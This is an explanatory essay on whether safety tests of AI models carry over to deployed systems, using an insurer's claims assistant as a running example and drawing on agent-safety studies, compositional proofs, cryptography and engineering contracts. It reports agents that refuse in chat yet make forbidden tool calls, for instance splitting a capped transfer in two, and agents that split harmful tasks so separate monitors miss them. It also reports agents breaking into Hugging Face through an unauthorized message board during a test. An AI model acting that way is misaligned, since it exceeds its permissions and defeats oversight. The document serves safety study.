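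On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, which was a weaker claim than saying that Astra could carry out such attacks. Strong test results only remove the evidence that a model can't attack a real, defended system. They do not show that it can, for the same reasons that a high score does not show that any other system will work.

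OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

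Acting early was sensible, because during those three and a half weeks OpenAI could no longer justify lighter controls by arguing that the model was incapable. A developer in this position needs safeguards that would work even if the model turned out to be capable. Showing that safeguards work is harder than showing that a model failed a test, because the developer has to show that they hold up against people trying to get around them.

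### What a sound rule-out has to document

An outsider can rely on a rule-out only if its authors record enough to check each premise:

- **The harm and the people.** The record should name the outcome, the kind of attacker and the number of attempts it covers. It should also state how the developer will release the model. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open model after people have copied it, so a case for releasing one has to look further ahead.
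- **The routes.** The developer should list the routes it considered and explain why each needs the tested skill. Government specialists may have to check the list, because some methods of attack are secret.
- **The threshold.** A developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to pick tasks that its model does badly, so it helps if outsiders review the choice. The threshold also needs reliable results from people. In the safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's, the human results were noisy, and the comparison reversed on two of five tasks.
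- **The soundness of the tasks.** A known correct solution should pass, and someone who has seen only the instructions should also be able to pass.
- **The elicitation.** This includes the prompts, tools, harnesses, further training and token limits, with the best result as well as the average. If performance was still rising when the budget ran out, the test has not found the model's limit. Independent reviewers should be able to read transcripts of the attempts.
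- **Outside help.** The record should state what the testers assumed about an attacker's skills, private data and access to other models, and how much margin the threshold leaves for help they did not test.
- **The expiry.** A rule-out needs a model version, a date and a list of changes that would end it, such as a better harness.

The insurer's test of 200 false records would support only a narrow claim of this kind. If the testers had tried several good harnesses and found no further improvement, they could say that assessors would probably accept fewer than 1.5 per cent of the records this version of the model writes without expert help. The result would not show that the model is useless to a dishonest clinic, which might employ a doctor to correct the records, or might steal the money in some other way.

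## Whether a model that behaves safely makes a safe system

The insurer also wants to know whether its own claims assistant could do serious damage. Suppose a tester sends the model 1,000 improper requests, such as a stranger asking for a neighbour's medical record, and the model refuses every one. The insurer concludes that the assistant is safe.

A model that behaves safely in testing makes a safe system if the system can do harm only through the model's outputs, the model behaves in the system as it did in the test, and parts that are safe separately are also safe together.

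### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, distinguishes the reliability of a part from the safety of a system. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Neither implies the other, because specifications can omit how the parts affect one another.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Nobody has data from the landing, but investigators identified a probable cause. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could turn off the engines. When the legs unfolded high above the surface, the jolt could make the sensors give a brief false signal. The software's requirements did not mention such signals. The software probably stored one, treated it as a landing when it began checking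 for touchdown, and turned off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs had unfolded as designed, and the software had followed its written requirements.

The claims assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose the model has to send a clerk any urgent request it cannot decide, and does so every time. The software adds these requests to a queue, which the clerks clear every working day, as their contracts require. A request that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday, and a patient goes without treatment. A test of the model would still mark its decision as correct.

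Safety engineers traditionally start from the setting in which people will use a system. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout and speed limits. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns a general model before anyone has chosen an application, including whether it produces harmful content or could evade human control. The 1,000 refusals are upstream evidence, but the weekend delay is a downstream problem because it depends on the clerks' hours.

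A more careful model might have told the patient to phone someone, but a tester would think to check for such a warning only after learning when the clerks work.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Many safety tests give a model a request in a chat and check whether it refuses. A model with tools can also take actions, and several research groups have tested whether good behaviour in chat carries over to tool use.

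Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to avoid the limit. They wrote 250 requests and tested two open models on each one under three conditions: in text only, with tools that let prohibited transfers go through, and with tools that blocked them. This made 1,500 runs. None of the requests was an attack, although some were ambiguous, required arithmetic, or claimed special authority or an emergency. The table shows how often the models broke the rules, counting blocked attempts as violations.

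| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B, text | Llama 3.1 70B, tools | Mistral 7B, text | Mistral 7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claiming authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Claiming an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the model refused in text to transfer $2,000 because of the limit. With tools, it made two transfers of $1,000.

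According to the paper's abstract, both models followed the rules perfectly in text, but only Llama did. Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18 per cent of cases, and in emergencies it did no better in text than with tools. Some of the violations with tools may be arithmetic mistakes. Both models are old, and the only task was transferring money. Still, an insurer that tested Llama in chat would have seen a perfect record and learned nothing about how it would handle payments.

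*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of tasks, testing five open models on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had one version for chat and others for a model with tools, and a program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data. The paper's main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those, or 52 per cent.

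The published rates also let us calculate how often each model made an unsafe call on the requests it had not refused in chat:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

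All five models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call when they had refused in chat, so the chat test gives some information. It is weak evidence for Qwen, which was almost as likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused as when it had not. Command R looks the safest mainly because it called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of having tools, because the wording changed too. The chat versions did not mention tools, while the others asked for particular ones by name, so part of the difference may come from the more direct instructions. An insurer has the same problem, since instructions in a working system rarely match those in a chat test.

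Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In each one, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. This activity was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. But restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker activity therefore explains only part of the failure.

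*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs across six regulated fields. About three-quarters of the runs contained improper requests, most of which used known tricks for getting around refusals. In some runs, the model's final message refused the request although the model had already attempted a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the model had standing instructions to check first that an action was authorised. Those 219 runs made up about 5 per cent of the improper requests with those instructions, and each of the six models had at least one.

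In four of the six fields, the scoring treated any call to a tool that opens sensitive data as forbidden, so a model would have failed even if it opened a record, saw that it was private and declined to reveal it. For an insurer, opening the record may already breach privacy, but it is less serious than passing the contents to a stranger.

The standing instructions made a large difference in both studies. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, rewording the instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. In Gupta and colleagues' study, adding safety reminders reduced the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma, but only from 25 to 23 per cent for Mistral.

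Other aids also help some models and not others. In a blinded comparison of 180 transcripts from three leading models, an aid meant to help users verify a model's answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. A developer who replaces a system's model therefore cannot assume that the existing safeguards will have the same effect on the new one.

### Safe parts that are dangerous together

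Even if the model behaved in the system exactly as it did in the test, the insurer would still need the third premise. A small example shows that premise is not always true.

Suppose that one agent in the insurer's office can change a hospital's registered bank account, and another can approve payments. Stealing a payment requires both. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, sets out such a case formally. Call the two capabilities u₁ and u₂ and the forbidden outcome f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible:

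{u₁, u₂} → f

The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that someone who has them can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure does not contain f. Here,

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so the first agent is safe;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so the second agent is safe;
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two together are unsafe.

The example depends on f requiring both capabilities. If every rule required only one capability, anything the pair could reach would be within reach of one agent alone, so the pair would be safe if both agents were.

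Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. He correctly concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the system, but this doesn't mean that most systems with individually checked parts are unsafe. The proof treats each capability as either present or absent, and assumes that the agents share everything they have. It contains no probabilities, so it gives no estimate of how often real agents combine in this way. Spera did find that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks included a step with several joint requirements, but these were ordinary tasks, not accidents.

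Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no list of agents approved as safe to combine can be perfect. For example, suppose sender A1 sends the number 1 and sender A2 sends the number 2. Receiver B1 does something dangerous if it receives 1, receiver B2 does something dangerous if it receives 2, and both otherwise stop. All four agents are safe alone, because the senders only send and the receivers get no message.

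A perfect list would allow exactly the safe pairs. A1 is safe with B2, so both must be on the list. A2 is safe with B1, so they must be on it too. But the list then also allows A1 with B1, which is unsafe.

If the insurer approved neither receiver, every pair of approved agents would be safe, but the list would also exclude two harmless pairs. The result also depends on what "safe alone" means, since a tester who sent the receivers a few numbers would soon discover the danger. Testing would be much harder with longer triggers. If a receiver reacted to a single eight-digit number, a test that sent it 1,000 different random eight-digit numbers would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the trigger.

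Franco and Gershenson also show that agents can divide a harmful task so that no single step is forbidden. For example, one agent might list which patients visited a clinic on each date, while another lists the diagnoses made on each date. Neither list reveals anyone's illness, but together they may. If each agent has its own monitor, both steps look harmless. A monitor that sees both agents' work could notice the combination, but agents from different companies may not share a monitor.

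Franco and Gershenson compare their proof with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of cyber skills. One agent had opened a message board without permission, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Franco and Gershenson suggest that the behaviour spread from agent to agent like an infection. This is plausible, but the incident alone does not show that the agents would have behaved well separately. Testing that would require running the same agents without the message board.

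There is little evidence about how often safe parts combine into an unsafe system. Cartagena and Teixeira cite experiments in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. That rate applies to deliberate attacks, and ordinary use may rarely produce such sequences. Franco and Gershenson claim that nobody can verify safety completely, not that safe agents are impossible. Engineers can often use contracts, which specify what each part may assume about the others, to show that a particular system is safe if its parts are.

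### Whether safety can belong to a model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a stronger position in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety without specifying the setting.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email asking someone to open a link. The email may be identical to an honest one, because the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any email that asks someone to open a link. Similarly, an honest clinic and a dishonest one might give a model the same request to write up a knee examination. The only difference is whether the examination took place, which the model cannot check.

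Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, for example in email filters. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past requests, which may number in the hundreds and together reveal much more than any single request. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in testing models, mainly as an early warning of what attackers could soon do.

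Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting. He thinks choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful no matter how it is used.

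Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing where harmful and harmless requests look the same and refusing both would make a model much less useful, as with writing emails. Refusing to produce nude images reduces usefulness less, and they consider this a worthwhile trade-off, although the model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. A rule in the model can therefore work without knowledge of the setting if the developer is willing to turn away some legitimate users.

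The argument is weaker for agents that break rules on their own initiative. In the simulated bank, the models' instructions included the transfer limit, so they had the information they needed to follow it. Better training might reduce such failures. Harm may also occur before there is a product or a customer. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) raises the possibility that an AI could escape during training. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, although the agents' tools and network access were still part of a system that somebody had built.

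O'Keefe claims that making the model safer is sometimes worthwhile. That can be true even if a safer model is not enough to make the system safe, so his position does not justify the insurer's inference.

### Limiting what an unsafe model can do

Leveson's distinction also means that a system can be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a program that can only label a picture "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The model inside cannot do anything else, however clever or badly behaved it is.

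This system is safe because nothing important depends on the label. Limiting a model's outputs makes a system safe only if the worst permitted output is tolerable. If the insurer limited its model to the words "cover" and "refuse", the model could no longer leak a medical record, but it could still refuse to cover cancer treatment.

Financial losses are easier to limit. Suppose the insurer's software pays only into accounts that hospitals registered in advance, and stops after $20,000 a day until a clerk has reviewed the payments. Whatever the model does, the insurer can then lose at most $20,000 between reviews, as long as the software works and the model cannot change it. The insurer only has to check a short piece of ordinary software, which is much easier than predicting how a language model will behave in every situation.

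Cartagena and Teixeira tested controls of this kind. In some runs, a program blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. This made the system safer by reducing leaks in all six models, but it had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

The simulated bank shows a similar difference between attempts and completed violations. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82 per cent of runs and completed them in 41 per cent. The second figure is half the first, as we would expect if the model tried equally often with and without the block, and the block, which was active in half the runs, stopped every attempt. Yu and colleagues point out that a tester who counted only completed transfers would miss many attempts.

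A control has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. A program that checks each payment separately would allow two transfers of $1,000, so the insurer also needs a limit on the total. A short list of approved tools may also give little protection. Franco and Gershenson show that if one of the tools can run any code the agent writes, the agent can use it to do things not on the list.

If a model keeps attempting forbidden actions, even a good control will occasionally fail to stop one. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 claims a month, the model attempts a forbidden payment on 5 per cent of them, and the control misses 1 per cent of attempts. On average, five forbidden payments will go out each month. Halving either the model's attempts or the control's miss rate would halve that number, so there is still reason to train the model to behave well. *Position* (2026), a paper about controlling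 what models can do, recommends combining limits on the training data, changes to the model itself and controls on the finished system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

The 1 per cent also has to come from attempts like the ones this model makes. A well-behaved model would hardly test the control. To find out whether the limits hold, the insurer could replace the model with a specialist who tries to steal as much as possible through the same tools, and count how much money leaves the accounts.

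## When a guarantee about a part does carry over to the whole

A proof about one part of a system can sometimes justify a conclusion about the whole. Cryptographers use reductions, which turn any successful attack on the system into an attack on its core, and engineers use contracts between the parts. Both techniques require an exact description of how the parts affect one another, which a test of the core alone does not provide.

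### How a reduction works

Suppose each hospital attaches a tag to every claim so that the insurer can tell if anyone has altered it. The hospital calculates the tag from the claim and a secret key it shares with the insurer. Cryptographers call this method a *message authentication code*, or MAC. It is secure if an attacker without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid tag for a new claim, even after seeing the tags of many other claims. This chance is the attacker's *advantage*.

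Suppose the advantage against any one key is at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The insurer deals with q hospitals, each with its own random key, and an attacker needs to forge only one claim from any of them. To find the attacker's chances against the whole system, imagine an attacker who succeeds with probability a. Anyone who wanted to forge a tag under one particular unknown key could use this attacker as a tool:

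1. Pick one of the q hospitals at random and let the unknown key be its key.
2. Make up random keys for all the other hospitals.
3. Run the attacker against this imitation of the system.
4. If the attacker forges a claim from the chosen hospital, use it as the forgery.

The attacker cannot tell which hospital has the unknown key, so a forgery will be from that hospital with probability 1/q. The whole procedure succeeds with probability a/q, which cannot exceed the limit for a single key. Therefore

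advantage against the system ≤ q × advantage against the core

With 10,000 hospitals, the limit for the system is about 2⁻⁶⁷, which is still negligible. A very large messaging service might use 2⁴⁰ keys, or about a trillion. Its limit is then 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, compared with about one in a trillion trillion for each key. With that many keys, a core limit of 2⁻³⁰ would give a system limit of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which rules out nothing because a probability can never exceed 1.

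The designers can rely only on the limit they have proved. A better proof might give a lower limit, so a large q does not mean that an attack exists. The designers also have to allow for the time the procedure takes, because the core must resist an attacker who has long enough to run the original attack and imitate the rest of the system. A useful guarantee for the core therefore specifies the attacker's resources. For example, *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) defines the security of a MAC as a limit on the chance of forgery for a given running time, number of tags seen and total length of messages.

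The proof holds however the attacker works, but only if the imitation behaves exactly like the real system. If the hospitals had all derived their keys from one master password, a set of independent random keys would not imitate them, and the limit would not apply.

### Secure parts in the wrong order

The insurer also wants the claims kept secret, so the hospitals must encrypt them. Cryptographers define secrecy with a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one and guesses which it was. Here the attacker's advantage is the probability of guessing correctly minus one half.

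A designer with a secure encryption method and a secure MAC can combine them in three ways. In 2001, as Krawczyk explains, three widely used internet protocols had each chosen a different one:

- SSL, which protected web pages, calculated the tag from the message and then encrypted both.
- IPSec, which protected network connections, encrypted the message and then calculated the tag from the encrypted text.
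- SSH, which protected remote logins, encrypted the message, calculated the tag from the original message and sent the tag unencrypted beside the encrypted text.

The SSH method can fail even if both parts are secure. Suppose we take a secure MAC and add the first bit of the message to the end of each tag. The new tags are just as hard to forge, because a forger still has to produce a valid tag of the old kind. But anyone who sees a tag can now read that first bit, so if it records whether a claim is urgent, the encryption no longer hides the urgency. An attacker can win the guessing game every time by choosing two messages with different first bits.

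Both parts still meet their guarantees. Unforgeability concerns only whether someone can produce a valid tag, and the secrecy of the encryption covers only the encrypted text. *Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Namprempre, 2000) examines all three methods under several definitions of security and, for each case, either proves the combination secure or gives a counterexample.

Encrypting the tag, as SSL did, stops this leak but not all others. Krawczyk gives a counterexample that uses a perfectly secret cipher, which reveals nothing to an eavesdropper. The sender first encodes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10. The sender then encrypts the result by flipping each bit where a random string shared with the receiver has a 1. After decrypting, the receiver rejects any message that contains the pair 11, because that pair has no meaning in the code.

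An attacker can now flip both bits of the first pair while the message is in transit. If the original bit was 1, the pair changes from 01 to 10 or the reverse, which still means 1, so the tag matches and the receiver accepts the message. If it was 0, the pair becomes 11 and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker learns the bit by watching whether the receiver accepts, and can discover a password by repeating this each time someone sends it. The attacker has forged nothing and could not have learned anything by listening alone.

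IPSec's order prevents both attacks. Because the receiver checks the tag against the encrypted text, it rejects every altered message in the same way, whatever the original message contained. A tag that reveals part of its input reveals only encrypted text, which the attacker can already see. Krawczyk reports that he and Ran Canetti proved that this order gives a secure channel with any secure encryption and any secure MAC, even if the attacker controls the network and some of the participants.

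SSL was not broken in practice. Krawczyk proves that its order is safe with the two kinds of encryption it then used, but warns that this safety is fragile. With one of them, the order is secure only if the message and tag are encrypted together. Replacing the cipher with one that keeps messages equally secret could therefore make the system insecure.

Even the safe order's security depends on details of the definitions. Bellare and Namprempre assumed that the encryption method makes its own random choices. But many real methods take a starting value from outside, and Rogaway, Shrimpton and Namprempre showed in *Reconsidering Generic Composition* (2014) that this changes which combinations are secure. For example, if the tag covers the encrypted text but not the starting value, an attacker may be able to change the start of the message unnoticed. The paper calls the version of encrypt-then-authenticate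 in the international standard ISO 19772 "completely wrong".

### Guarantees for any surroundings

A reduction usually covers one fixed arrangement of parts, but real software runs alongside many other programs, some of which an attacker may control. Canetti introduced *universal composability* in 2000 to give guarantees that hold whatever else is running.

The designers first describe an ideal version of the part. An ideal secure channel, for instance, is a trusted messenger who delivers each message unchanged and tells the attacker only how long it is. The designers must then prove that no outside observer can tell the real part from the ideal one, even if the observer chooses the messages, sees what arrives, runs other programs at the same time and works with the attacker throughout. With the ideal version, a program called the simulator must generate everything the attacker would have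 seen from the real part, using only what the messenger reveals.

The leaky tag fails this test. The observer sends a message and compares its first bit with the last bit of the tag. In the real system, the two bits always match. The simulator receives only the length of the message, so the tag it generates matches half the time.

If an observer can barely tell a real part from its ideal version, designers can prove a larger system secure with the ideal part in place and then substitute the real one. Each substitution weakens the guarantee by at most the observer's advantage in telling the two apart. For a system with 2²⁰ channels, about a million, and an advantage of at most 2⁻⁶⁰ for each, the total is at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The designers need to prove the part secure only once, and can then use it in systems that nobody had planned at the time.

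For some tasks, no method can meet this requirement without help, such as a random string that everyone trusts. The requirement also covers only what the ideal description includes. If the description leaves out how long the computer takes to reply, a system that leaks secrets through its timing could still have a valid proof.

Nobody has a proof of this kind for a language model's decisions. The insurer would need an exact description of the right decision on every possible claim, and the observer could then distinguish the model from the ideal by finding one claim that the model gets wrong.

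### CAPTCHAs and hard AI problems

In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed using hard AI problems for security. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that a computer can set and mark and that most people can solve but current programs cannot. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening thousands of accounts.

The argument is a reduction. Anyone who wrote a program that could reliably pass the test could use it to solve the AI problem behind the puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues saw either outcome as useful, because either the test keeps programs out or somebody has made progress in AI.

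The reduction concerns programs that solve the puzzle, whereas the website's purpose in using it is to prevent automatic accounts. People can solve the puzzles for a program. The website may accept the same answer twice or have another registration page without a puzzle. It may choose its pictures from a small collection, which would make the puzzle easier than the problem in the proof. In all these cases, programs can create accounts without anyone having solved the AI problem.

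A program can harm the website without being good at the puzzle. If it reads the letters correctly 1 per cent of the time, it has hardly solved the AI problem, but 100,000 attempts would give it about 1,000 accounts. So the proof has to show that any program that succeeds often enough to harm the website could be used to solve the AI problem, and the website has to limit the number of attempts.

There is also less reason to believe the core problem is hard here than in most cryptography. It was considered hard because programs at the time could not solve it, but programs can now read distorted letters very well. A reduction shows only that the whole is at least as hard as the core, so once the core problem becomes easy, the proof is still correct but no longer guarantees any security.

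### How contracts fit together

A contract pairs an *assumption* A about a component's surroundings with a *guarantee* G about the component's behaviour. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does (A ⇒ G). If A is false, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does.

*End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small program that stores records in ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. One function picks a record's slot by dividing a number by the count of slots and taking the remainder. It assumes that the count is not zero, because dividing by zero would crash the program, and guarantees a result smaller than the count. Another module, written in a different programming language, uses the result to find the slot. This module always supplies a count of 10, so the assumption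 holds and the result is always one of the ten slots.

Wu and colleagues verified the modules separately and proved that the combined program was free of such errors. Their method works because each module's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee. Two modules that call each other, as these do, need extra care because each one's guarantee may hold only if the other's does. The usual solution is to show that neither module can be the first to break its guarantee.

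### A car that has to stop

Contracts can also connect software to the physical world. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle and then slows by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

The car will therefore stop in time if its three main parts satisfy these contracts:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
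|---|---|---|
| Detector | The air is clear and the obstacle is stationary | It reports the obstacle at least 30 metres away |
| Controller | The detector has reported an obstacle | Full braking begins within 0.5 seconds |
| Brakes | The speed is at most 15 m/s and the road is dry | The car slows by at least 5 m/s every second |

The calculation shows what the detector's developers have to achieve. A detector that finds every obstacle within 25 metres might get an excellent score in a short-range test, but it would not prevent the crash.

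If the road is wet rather than dry, as the brakes' contract assumes, the same car can crash even though all three parts satisfy their contracts. It might slow by only 3 m/s every second and need 45 metres to stop. If the detector reports an obstacle at exactly 30 metres, the car hits it at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. The brakes have still satisfied their contract because it doesn't cover wet roads. To prevent this, the car has to detect the wet road and drive more slowly.

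### Why 99 per cent per image is not enough

Suppose the detector examines 20 images a second and finds the obstacle in 99 per cent of the images that contain one. If an obstacle comes into view 37.5 metres away, the car takes half a second to reach the 30-metre point, which gives the detector ten images. One detection is enough, so the car fails to brake in time only if the detector misses the obstacle in all ten.

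If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses the obstacle in all ten images is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. But successive images are nearly the same. If low sun hides the obstacle in the first image, it will probably hide it in the next nine too. In the worst case, the detector misses the obstacle in all ten images on 1 per cent of encounters and detects it in all ten on the rest. The detection rate per image is still 99 per cent, but in a million encounters the car would brake too late 10,000 times.

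The detector's contract therefore has to cover the whole encounter. A tester could drive towards an obstacle many times in different conditions and count how often the detector reports it before the car comes within 30 metres. To estimate the failure rate from single images, the tester would have to know how strongly misses in different images depend on one another.

Failure rates also vary with the weather. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a modern detector on photographs taken from cars. It found 65 per cent of the 24,650 people in them, but only 5 of the 22 people photographed in fog at dawn or dusk. Suppose again that a detector gets ten images, and that its misses are independent once we know the weather. It would miss a person in all ten about once in 40,000 encounters at the overall rate, but about once in 13 at the rate in fog.

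Twenty-two people are too few to measure the rate in fog precisely, and Herd and colleagues include this uncertainty in their results. They give the detector a separate guarantee for each combination of weather and light, with a measure of how much data supports it. An engineer can then keep the car off the road in fog or collect more photographs. An engineer who saw only the overall figure of 65 per cent, which has a very small margin of error, would have seen no need for either.

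### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove one contract, test another in simulation and take a third from a manufacturer. The tool calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement and records which evidence the result depends on.

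The first case study is a simplified emergency braking system that has to keep a car away from the one in front. It has three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third, a camera with a machine-learning model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median, or middle, of the three readings.

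If the radar and laser readings are both within one metre of the true distance, the system's median reading must be too, whatever the camera's reading, because that reading can be the median only if it lies between the other two. The radar and laser guarantees both apply in 35 per cent of the simulated conditions, so the tool could spend all its testing time on the other 65 per cent.

To combine contracts, ScenicProver makes the same worst-case assumption as the earlier calculation for the claims assistant, that no two failures occur in the same run. If the distance is accurate in at least 97 per cent of runs and the brakes work as specified in at least 99 per cent, both hold in at least

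0.97 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.96

or 96 per cent of runs. The engineers therefore do not need to know whether the failures are independent, although the tool does assume that the pieces of evidence are. Two limits that each have 99.9 per cent confidence give a combined limit with 99.8 per cent confidence (0.999²).

Using the manufacturers' guarantees, Vin and colleagues showed after eight hours of simulation that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Without the guarantees, the same eight hours gave a lower bound of 91.55 per cent. With them, 15 minutes of simulation were enough to exceed that bound.

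The second case study was a drone flying along a wall. Proofs and assumed guarantees covered 53 per cent of the conditions, and the lower limit on the success rate rose from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore fell from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, about the improvement we would expect from simulating twice as many flights in the same time.

Neither result certifies a real vehicle. A limit of 94.59 per cent still allows the car to get too close in one run out of 18, which no regulator is likely to accept. Vin and colleagues assumed that the manufacturers' guarantees held and that the brakes would work 99 per cent of the time. They also modelled each sensor reading as the true distance plus an error, and their limits apply only to the simulation. But the case studies show that contracts can give a stronger result than testing the whole system for the same amount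 of time, if the assumptions are true.

An AI model wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, while people had taken a long time to write the car's. The engineers did not have to trust the model, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and a separate program checks each proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, which must prove to a checker that each action respects agreed limits before they can take it.

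### What is missing for learned components

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues reviewed what engineers would need to give such guarantees for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models. They recommend writing contracts for the learned parts, but point out that a contract only records what a part should do, and somebody still has to show that the part does it. Formal proof methods do not yet scale to models of this size, so the evidence is usually statistical.

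They also list several open problems, including how to write the specification. An engineer can define exactly what it means for a number to be smaller than ten, but cannot define in terms of pixels what counts as a pedestrian.

Whether a guarantee carries over also depends on whether the description used in its proof matches the world. A proof that the car brakes for every object on its list does not protect a pedestrian the detector failed to list. Zheng and colleagues want each part to pass on its uncertainty and to report when it has no reliable answer, since a later part may otherwise use a doubtful guess as if it were a fact.

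Combining the evidence is also unsolved in general. ScenicProver does it for two simplified systems. Herd and colleagues leave combining contracts for several parts to future work, and consider a complete statistical model of a whole vehicle infeasible in most cases. Retraining a model can also invalidate the evidence for its contract, but if the changed part still meets the same contract, engineers need to retest only that part.

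For now, Zheng and colleagues suggest not relying on the learned part for safety. Instead, a monitor watches the system and hands control to a simpler, verified controller when something goes wrong. Engineers then need contracts mainly for the monitor and the simple controller. This works well for dangers the monitor can measure, such as excessive speed, but it does not help with a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

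### A checklist for carry-over

A guarantee about a part supports a conclusion about the system if all of these conditions hold:

- The guarantee concerns something the system needs. Unforgeable tags do not keep the insurer's claims secret.
- It covers every input that the rest of the system can send, including inputs from an attacker.
- For each assumption, either another part or the setting ensures that it holds, or the system notices when it fails and does something safe. For example, the claims assistant could pass any claim with a missing page to a clerk.
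- Every route to the harm goes through the part.
- The proof or test takes account of anything the parts share, such as keys, data or a power supply.
- Any failure rate applies to the actual conditions of use and allows for failures with a common cause.
- The limit is still useful after adding up all the parts and all the occasions of use. A failure rate of one in a million per claim sounds negligible, but an insurer with 120,000 claims a year could have up to a 12 per cent chance of at least one failure.
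- The version in use is the one that the engineers analysed, or they have shown that the new version satisfies the same contract.

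## How whole systems are tested

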